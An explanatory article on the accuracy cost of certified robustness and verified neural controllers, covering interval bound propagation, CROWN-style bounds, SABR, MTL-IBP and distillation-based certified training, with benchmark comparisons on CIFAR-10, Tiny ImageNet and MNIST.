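# What certified robustness and verified neural controllers cost in accuracy and performance

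## What is guaranteed, and how is the loss in performance measured?

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change to a neural network's input, up to a stated size, can alter the network's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Control engineers want a similar proof for the neural networks that steer machines, showing that the machine will stay out of dangerous states or will settle at its target. Networks with either kind of proof have usually mislabelled more images, steered more cautiously or been much smaller than ordinary networks.

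Proofs are in demand because ordinary networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make the network get it wrong. On a photograph, the change can be too faint to see. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack, includes one ordinary network for reference, which labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly but 0.0% once an attacker may alter them slightly. Newer designs are also vulnerable. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 97.88% to 0.00% under AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks that RobustBench also uses.

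The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change to an input that a guarantee or a test covers, and researchers measure it in two main ways. An ℓ∞ radius limits the change to each colour value separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift each of them by up to 8 steps. An ℓ2 radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two scales differ so much that an accuracy figure means little without its norm and radius. For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, while a common ℓ2 radius for the same pictures is 0.5.

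### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, calls a classifier f ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that f labels correctly and at which f is ε-robust. Robustness alone is not enough, because a classifier that labels every input "cat" is robust at any radius but would score only 10% on CIFAR-10.

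Nobody can try every x′, so researchers usually cannot compute the true figure and approach it from two sides. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks. It can be too high, because an attack is a search and may miss a damaging perturbation that exists. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which someone has proved that the label holds under every allowed perturbation. It can be too low, because a proof attempt may fail on an input where the network is in fact robust. A sound proof never succeeds on an input where the network is not robust. Hence

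certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

One RobustBench entry lists all the measurable figures for a five-layer network from 2020, at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under attack is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two. The gap between them is about 40 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which the network still classifies correctly under attack but which have not been certified.

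For a given network, better attacks can only lower the empirical estimate, while better proof methods can only raise the certified one. RobustBench lists several networks whose empirical estimates fell in this way. One scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked it with perturbations they had found on the network it was built from.

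### What a verifier does, and what a certificate leaves open

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius and tries to prove that the network is robust to every perturbation of the input within that radius. Verifiers usually use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations is above zero, the label cannot change. Finding that smallest margin exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the computation can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

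An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin instead of its exact value. It typically does this with an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some it cannot. If the bound is above zero, the network is proven robust at that input. If it is below zero, the verifier returns "unknown". For example, if the smallest margin is 0.3 and the bound is −0.1, the network is robust at that input, but the verifier can't rule out a change of label.

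Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, a perturbed input that gets a different label. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the standard construction, branch and bound. The verifier starts with an incomplete bound. Where that bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into subproblems, bounds each one more tightly, and repeats this until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

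Complete verifiers can need a lot of time. Kaulen and colleagues stopped the verifier after 1,000 seconds per input, and verifying the networks from one training method at one radius still took 1,311 hours in total. An input that the verifier doesn't finish in time counts as unproved, as does an "unknown" from an incomplete verifier. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the computation allowed as well as on the network, though perhaps less than one might expect. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the total fell to 208 hours and the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy stayed the same.

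A certificate for one prediction proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently labels a lorry as a ship, a certificate only guarantees that it will keep doing so throughout the neighbourhood of that picture. Certified accuracy does include correctness, but only because test pictures come with labels, and a network in use has no labels to check against. The guarantee also covers only changes within the stated norm and radius, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 does not cover a picture rotated by ten degrees.

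### The same questions for controllers

A controller is a function, here usually a neural network, that receives the state of a system at each step and chooses an action. For a car, the state might include its position and speed, and the action might be how hard to brake. The system then moves to a new state, and the controller chooses again. If the system follows x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u the action, and the controller is u(t) = π(x(t)), then together they form the closed loop x(t+1) = g(x(t), π(x(t))). A reward scores each step, for instance by how far the car has got and how smoothly. The total reward measures the controller's performance, roughly as clean accuracy does for a classifier.

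For safety, the designer defines an unsafe set, such as all states in which the car touches the one in front. A safety proof shows that the closed loop never enters the unsafe set from any starting state in a stated set, either for a fixed number of steps or forever. A stability proof shows that the system settles at a target, and the set of starting states from which it does so is called the region of attraction. A controller can be safe without doing anything useful, for example by keeping the car parked, so a safety proof means little unless the reward is reported with it.

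Controllers are harder to verify in one respect, because the network's output at one step affects its input at the next. Slightly loose bounds can therefore get looser with each step the verifier computes. If the over-approximated set of reachable states overlaps the unsafe set, the result is "unknown", even if the real system would have stayed safe. The proof also covers only g, the engineer's model of the system, and the disturbances included in it, so it may not hold for a car whose worn tyres make it behave differently from g.

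Engineers can prove that the network itself behaves safely in the closed loop, in which case any loss appears in how the network acts and in how large it can be. Or they can leave the network unproved and add a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any it cannot prove safe. The network can then be any size, but the shield may also reject safe actions, a loss called conservatism.

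### Splitting the gap

When a network with a proof does worse than an ordinary one, several different things may be to blame. Robustness and provability are separate properties, as Brau and colleagues stress. Training with heavily altered images may produce a network that is very hard to fool and offers no means of proving it. A linear classifier has the opposite profile: a simple formula gives its exact distance from a change of label, and that distance may be tiny. Add the fact that many proof methods only cope with small networks, and the gap in clean accuracy falls into three parts:

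- the price of robustness itself: the accuracy of the best ordinary network minus that of the best robust network without a proof;
- the price of methods that do not scale: the accuracy of that robust network minus that of a robust network small enough to verify;
- the price of provability: the accuracy of the small robust network minus that of a network of the same size whose training also made a proof possible.

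The parts are defined so that they add up to the whole gap. They are not fully independent, because the loss from requiring a proof may differ between a small network and a large one, and it may not yet be possible to measure it on the large one. The same split applies to controllers, with reward in place of accuracy. For example, a car that keeps a safe distance arrives a little later, even if nothing has been proved about its controller.

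Differences in accuracy between RobustBench networks combine the losses from robustness and proof with the effects of network size and training data. Its ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy, its top robust network 93.68% and the verified five-layer network 44.73%. The one-point gap between the ordinary and robust networks understates the loss from robustness, because the robust network is much larger and its designers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. The 49-point gap between the robust and verified networks includes a penalty for size, because the verified network is much smaller than the other two.

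### Matched and best-available comparisons

A matched comparison uses networks with the same architecture, data and task, some with the guarantee and some without. A best-available comparison uses the best network of each kind, whatever its size. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with both kinds of baseline. Nearly all of these robust networks lack proofs, so the averages mostly measure the accuracy lost to robustness rather than to the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the robust networks trailed the best ordinary network by 12.01 points on average, and ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by 7.59 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the two gaps at 4/255 were 17.88 and 8.52 points.

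The larger figures overstate the loss due to robustness, because they also include the effects of differences in network size, design and training data. The widest gap on the CIFAR-10 list, 54.77 points, is for the verified five-layer network, which Bunzel's method compares with the best existing image classifier. That may still be the right comparison for someone choosing what to deploy, since they would be giving up the best ordinary network.

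Matched comparisons can understate the loss. If the proof method limits networks to five layers, comparing two five-layer networks hides the performance lost by not using a deeper one. The ordinary network may also have been trained less well. Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from the original training recipes, although improved ones exist, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had additional training data. One robust ImageNet network scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, which I think suggests a weak baseline rather than robustness without a loss in accuracy. For 94 of the 184 networks with a match, there was no published figure for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used one for a related architecture.

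Tuning can distort either kind of comparison. Methods that train networks for provability have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Many of these methods use interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. A paper that reports only one setting may make a method look worse than it is. Kaulen and colleagues searched the settings systematically and raised the clean accuracy of one 2020 method by nearly 6 points over the best published results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They also found that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, the results were always worse, so many published figures are probably somewhat too high.

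### Reference figures

The later comparisons need a baseline for the performance of ordinary networks. Besides CIFAR-10, the usual datasets are ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 100,000 images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. *Unleashing Foundation Vision Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest Tiny ImageNet result, achieved by adapting a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million other images.

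| Dataset | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary network | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | Bunzel |
| Tiny ImageNet | 94.21% | Li and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 91.00% | Bunzel |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records date from 2020 and 2022 and have hardly improved since. *DINOv3* (2025) seems to reach 99.6% on CIFAR-10, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The Tiny ImageNet figure depends heavily on pretraining, so it is a demanding standard for a network trained only on the dataset's own images. *MSCViT* (2025), a small network designed for small datasets, reached 72.11%.

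The best robust accuracy without a proof on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 is 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for a vision transformer adversarially trained mostly on synthetic images. RobustBench does not list this network, and its top entry has 73.71%. Wu and colleagues tested only with AutoAttack, and their figure may fall slightly, since stronger attacks have lowered the figures for other entries.

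## Why does training for a proof lower accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, gives robustness that verifiers usually can't prove. To get proofs, researchers use certified training, which computes a provable bound on how badly the network could do near each training picture and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Training repeats this calculation many times for every picture, so the bounds must be quick to compute, and that makes them loose. Much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from this looseness, because the network must become robust in a way that can be proved with loose bounds.

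### Passing intervals through a network

Most current methods build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made practical for large networks. Each neuron's two bounds form an interval with centre μ and half-width r. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. The intervals pass through it as follows:

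new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W| r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The new centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the neuron's value lies between 1.0 and 1.6.

An affine layer usually feeds into a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Its output never decreases as its input grows, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of the interval. For example, [1.0, 1.6] stays the same, [−0.2, 0.4] becomes [0, 0.4], and [−0.5, −0.1] becomes [0, 0]. A ReLU is active if its whole input interval is above zero, inactive if the whole interval is below zero, and unstable if the interval contains zero. The full calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

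IBP gives each neuron in an affine layer the tightest bounds its input intervals allow, but the bounds can become loose when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same input. Suppose the first layer copies an input x in [−1, 1] into two neurons, and the second layer subtracts one from the other. The output is x − x, which is always 0. But each neuron has the interval [−1, 1] and the second layer's weights are 1 and −1, so the output's half-width is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and IBP returns [−2, 2]. IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so its bounds include the impossible case where one is 1 and the other is −1. With a ReLU after each copy, IBP returns [−1, 1], though the true output is still 0.

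*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this looseness by propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box containing all the true outputs divided by the width of the box IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, while the tightness in the x − x example is 0.

The errors also compound with depth. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most affine layers widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. A ReLU might halve the width. Even at the low end, three affine layers with two ReLUs between them would make an interval 250 times wider. In the paper's example of a tiny two-class network, the smallest margin is 0.3, but intervals give a lower bound of −0.6, which is too low for a proof.

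### How the verified loss shapes the network

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), where mᵢ is the correct class's margin over another class i, and the sum runs over all the other classes. The loss falls as these margins grow. IBP supplies a lower bound on each margin, and putting those bounds into the formula in place of the margins gives the verified loss. Since a smaller margin always means a larger loss,

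adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

The adversarial loss is the loss at the perturbation an attack found, the worst-case loss is the loss at the most damaging perturbation that exists, and the verified loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the tiny network, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.55 and the verified loss is ln(1 + e^0.6) = 1.04. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, but the attack may miss a more damaging perturbation. Certified training minimises the verified loss, so if it succeeds, the worst-case loss must be small as well.

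In this example, though, nearly half of the verified loss comes from loose bounds, and training reduces that part too. Each margin bound is roughly a centre minus a half-width. Training can raise the centre by making the network better at telling the classes apart, or it can reduce the half-width. Weights with smaller absolute values reduce the half-width, and so do inactive neurons, because their output interval is [0, 0]. Both changes limit what the network can fit. Small weights make its scores respond less to fine detail, and a neuron that is inactive for a picture contributes nothing to that picture's scores. Researchers call this over-regularisation.

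On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 26.2% of ReLUs were active on a typical picture in an IBP-trained network, against 36.5% in an adversarially trained one. When they used IBP to bound the whole region of allowed perturbations, 1.18% of the ReLUs in the first network were unstable, meaning they might switch between active and inactive, against 65.5% in the second. A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its ReLUs switches, so the IBP-trained network is close to linear around each picture. This makes it easy to verify but severely restricts the functions it can compute.

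Training with interval bounds (IBP) also adapts the network to that particular calculation, which can make it easy to verify with intervals without making it easy to verify in general. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it at ε = 0.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Intervals alone left 8.21% of the test pictures uncertified. A solver that needs far more computation lowered this only to 8.05%, so the normally loose interval method was almost exact for this network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) checked a smaller IBP-trained network at the same radius with CROWN, a method whose bounds are usually much tighter than intervals. CROWN left 65.26% of the pictures uncertified, compared with 10.68% for intervals.

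### Four training losses

**IBP.** Gowal and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the verified loss:

L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, to 0.5 in the work of Gowal and colleagues. A higher final value favours clean accuracy over certified accuracy. The radius starts at 0 and rises slowly, because the bounds of an untrained network are so loose that training at the full radius tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues often trained at a larger radius than the one they tested, which made the networks' robustness carry over better to new images.

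**CROWN-IBP.** Zhang and colleagues wanted tighter bounds, particularly early in training. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two sloping lines. If the ReLU's input z lies in [l, u], then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its line until only the network's input is left. This keeps some of the dependency that intervals lose. In the x − x example without ReLUs, the two copies of x cancel and the bound is exactly 0. With ReLUs and α = ½, the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, so the bounds are [−½, ½], compared with [−1, 1] from intervals.

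Full CROWN needs a backward pass for the neurons of every layer, which is too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and runs only one backward pass, from the final scores. Its loss is

CROWN-IBP training minimizes L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver, where L_clean is the loss on ordinary inputs and L_ver is the loss computed from lower bounds on the classification margins under all allowed perturbations. These bounds are a weighted average of the bounds from two methods, (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP. Lowering κ puts less weight on ordinary inputs and more on the worst-case bounds, so the trained network can be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

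A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the verified loss still bounds the worst-case loss. Zhang and colleagues usually lowered β from 1 to 0 as the radius grew, so that training began with the tighter bounds and finished with plain intervals. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β at 1. Changing κ can affect clean accuracy much more than certified accuracy. At 8/255, ending at κ = 0.5 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy by almost 10 points and lowered certified accuracy by just under 2 points.

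**SABR.** An IBP-trained network can be verified with the same intervals that trained it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, point out that better verifiers have made this less important. If a branch-and-bound verifier will do the final proof, the training bounds need not be valid, only useful. Müller and colleagues exploit this with SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. SABR first attacks the picture to find a damaging perturbation. It then draws a small box of half-width λε around the attacked point, moving the point inwards if the box would stick out of the allowed region, and applies IBP to that box alone:

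L = L_ver, computed on the box of half-width λε around the attacked point.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.05, so each box had a half-width of 0.1/255. They proved that when a ReLU's inputs tend to be negative, as they do in trained networks, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. Shrinking the box twentyfold therefore reduces the looseness by more than a factor of twenty.

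With SABR, the share of active ReLUs rose to 35.9%, almost the level of adversarial training, while only 3.67% were unstable over the full region. SABR also conflicts less than IBP with learning the ordinary task. Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the direction in which each training loss pushes the weights and the direction that would most reduce the clean loss. It was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

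Lowering λ step by step raised clean accuracy throughout. The accuracy certifiable with intervals fell quickly, as expected, but the accuracy certifiable with a complete verifier rose at first and fell only when λ became very small. So plain IBP loses some clean accuracy without gaining any robustness, provided that someone is willing to spend the extra computation on a complete verifier.

**MTL-IBP.** *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reaches a similar compromise without a small box. Its MTL-IBP loss mixes the adversarial and verified losses directly:

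L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss, a property the paper calls expressivity. Suppose an attack on the tiny network above finds a margin of 0.5, when the true minimum is 0.3. The adversarial loss is then 0.47, and the worst-case loss is 0.55. The mixture is 0.53 with α = 0.1, just below the worst-case loss, and 0.76 with α = 0.5, well above it. The mixture is therefore an adjustable estimate of the worst-case loss, not a bound on it. A larger α makes the network easier to verify but lowers its clean accuracy.

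Other settings in SABR and MTL-IBP also affect the trade-off between clean accuracy and guarantees. SABR can multiply the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, and MTL-IBP can run its attack over a larger radius than the one it certifies. Kaulen and colleagues found that these settings interact, so λ or α alone does not determine the trade-off. In their systematic search, SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave the stronger guarantees.

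### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Replacing loose bounds with tighter ones in training has often made results worse. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small MNIST network with five relaxations, which are ways of over-approximating what a network's layers do. The five were IBP; CROWN; CROWN-IBP with β kept at 1; hBox, which treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals for unstable ReLUs; and DeepZ, which encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. They measured tightness by how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinary network over a range of radii.

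| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Loss continuous? | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% |

A strictly tighter relaxation cannot make the best achievable result worse. Since hBox can certify anything IBP can, the weights that IBP training found would score at least as well under hBox. Training with hBox fails to find weights that good, so the problem must lie in the search. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

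One is discontinuity. Adding a weight w to the earlier ReLU example makes the output ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is still always 0. While w is just below 1, both ReLUs are unstable, so hBox uses intervals and its lower bound on the output is close to −2. At w = 1 the ReLUs become active, hBox switches to their exact values, and the bound jumps to 0. The slope just before the jump points away from it, because the bound gets worse as w approaches 1. CROWN's bounds can also jump, because it sets the lower line's slope α to either 0 or 1, depending on which fits better. IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps.

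The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. When the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable ReLU, and u and l also depend on the weights, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a worst-case degree of 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

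The table fits this account, but five relaxations can't prove much, especially when all except IBP have at least one of the two faults. In a more convincing experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP's intervals, either by a constant amount or by an amount that varied in jumps. The version with jumps was always tighter. With few jumps it also trained slightly better, certifying 81.8% against 80.0%, but with very many jumps it averaged only 57.0%, and results varied widely between runs. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one property usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

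Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss. They replaced the loss at weights θ by its average over random weights nearby:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ′), with θ′ drawn from a normal distribution around θ with standard deviation σ.

Averaging the loss turns jumps into slopes and makes shallow dips shallower. Balauca and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable. However, σ must be chosen carefully. On one small network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum also disappeared.

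Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they tried two ways of estimating it. One compares the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights and moves towards the weights with the lower loss in each pair. It works even with relaxations that have no gradients, but it is very slow. The other averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the network. It is up to 40 times faster, but if the loss is discontinuous, the gradient it gives may be wrong on average.

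With the slow estimate, DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, now beat IBP on the same three-layer network at every radius tested. This supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. At the larger radii, however, IBP with ordinary training was still the best, perhaps because such radii need heavy regularisation anyway.

The paradox also seems to depend on the radius. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large radii. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues got about 8 points more certified accuracy with DeepPoly than with IBP before any smoothing, and smoothing with the faster estimate added just under 2 points. The main obstacle to using tight bounds at small radii may therefore be computing time. Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer networks that the leading IBP-based methods use, because DeepPoly's bounds take too long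 to compute.

### A radius for each picture, and a teacher

The losses so far treat every training picture alike. A clear picture of a ship and a blurred one that might be a lorry both have to be robust at the same ε, and forcing the blurred one to comply may distort the network's handling of many others. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, propose a method called ACERT that gives each picture its own radius. This is the largest radius at which IBP can currently certify the picture, up to a maximum ε_max. If the network mislabels the picture, the radius is 0 and the picture contributes only an ordinary loss. ACERT's loss is

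L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver, computed at the picture's own radius.

ACERT finds the radius by searching for the point where IBP's lower bound on the margin reaches zero. The bound falls steadily as the radius grows, so a standard root-finding algorithm usually needs only two to four steps, each requiring another pass of IBP. Nurlanov and colleagues show that a training step that raises the bound at that point also enlarges the radius, because it moves the zero outwards. If the network can certify an image only up to 3/255, ACERT starts training on it at 3/255 and the radius gradually grows, whereas ordinary IBP would train on it at the full 8/255.

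The drawback is that ACERT no longer aims for a guarantee at one fixed radius. Nurlanov and colleagues judge it mainly by the average certified radius over the test images, and a network can score well on that measure while certifying fewer images at the full ε.

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced, changes the adversarial half of the MTL-IBP loss. It uses distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher here has the same architecture as the student, and adversarial training has already made it robust in tests. Its weights stay fixed. The teacher receives the clean picture, the student receives an attacked version, and the loss is

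L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on clean picture ‖ student on attacked picture) + α · L_ver

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. As before, α sets the balance between accuracy and ease of proof.

Melis and colleagues prove that the first term has the same effect on the student as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. Suppose the teacher gives a blurred picture a 70% chance of being a lorry and a 30% chance of being a ship. Training with the true label, "lorry", keeps pushing the student towards 100%, while training with the teacher's probabilities stops pushing at 70%. This may leave the student freer to satisfy the interval bounds, although the proof does not establish that.

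The teacher is not used to compute the bounds, and it adds only one run of a second network to each training step. An earlier method, CC-DIST, trains the student to match a robust teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities, and uses interval bounds in the matching. When Melis and colleagues compared the two kinds of matching in the same set-up, matching output probabilities gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy.

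## How much accuracy do networks trained with interval bounds give up?

Most research on certified training uses a seven-layer image network called CNN7, so results can be compared on the same architecture. With ordinary training, CNN7 labels 91.27% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly. The version with the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 labels about 79% correctly, and the version with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 labels about 54% correctly.

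In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained CNN7 with ordinary, adversarial and certified methods in a single codebase. The table shows their results beside those of Kaulen and colleagues and Melis and colleagues. Melis and colleagues also quote figures for CC-DIST, the method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Kaulen and colleagues trained many versions of each method, and the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy.

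| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – | Mao and colleagues |
| Adversarial | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 | Mao and colleagues |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | Mao and colleagues |
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 | Kaulen and colleagues |
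| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 | Mao and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 | Mao and colleagues |
| SABR | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | Mao and colleagues |
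| MTL-IBP | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 | Melis and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | Melis and colleagues |

The near-zero figures for adversarial training are extrapolations. Mao and colleagues gave their verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, and it could not prove the network robust on any of them. They also used a different verifier from the other two groups, so differences of a few tenths of a point between sources mean little.

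### The size of the gap

In a matched comparison at 2/255, adversarial training lowers CNN7's clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and AD-CERT lowers it by a further 9.5. On Tiny ImageNet, the two losses are 1.2 and 6.7 points. At 8/255, they are 12.6 and 25.0 points.

Almost all of the 25-point loss at 8/255 comes from making robustness provable, since the two networks are about equally hard to fool. Under attack, the adversarially trained network labels 35.93% of the pictures correctly and the AD-CERT network 36.69%. The size of the loss depends somewhat on the baseline. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the adversarially trained network that served as its teacher, which had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under attack. Against that baseline, the loss was 19.9 points.

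These figures are for networks chosen for certified accuracy, and a user can often recover much of the lost clean accuracy by giving up a little certified accuracy. At 2/255, one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, which is 2 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points less certified accuracy than the SABR network in the table. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-DIST comes within 3 points of adversarial training. On MNIST, an easy task, nearly all the clean accuracy is kept. At ε = 0.1, AD-CERT has 99.25% clean and 98.53% certified accuracy, while ordinary training gives 99.50% clean accuracy.

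A best-available comparison gives much larger gaps. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 99.50% clean accuracy, 45.8 points more than AD-CERT at 8/255. Using the most robust network without a proof, which has 95.76% clean accuracy, the gap splits as follows:

- robustness itself: 99.50 − 95.76 = 3.7 points;
- the limit on network size: 95.76 − 78.71 = 17.1 points;
- provability: 78.71 − 53.69 = 25.0 points.

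The middle figure also includes a difference in training data, because the 95.76% network was trained mostly on synthetic images. Provability still accounts for the largest part of the gap. At 2/255 the whole gap is only 20.3 points, of which 8.2 are the difference between the best ordinary network and an ordinary CNN7. On Tiny ImageNet the gap is 54 points, but an ordinary CNN7 is already 46 points below the record, so most of the gap is unrelated to robustness or proof.

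### Trade-off curves instead of single settings

Until recently, researchers usually compared new methods with published figures for older ones, even when the training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods under the same conditions. They also corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from a batch of pictures. In some code, for example, those statistics changed between the attack and the calculation of the loss. Networks trained with many of the published settings also overfitted, doing much better on their training pictures than on new ones, so Mao and colleagues penalised large weights more strongly.

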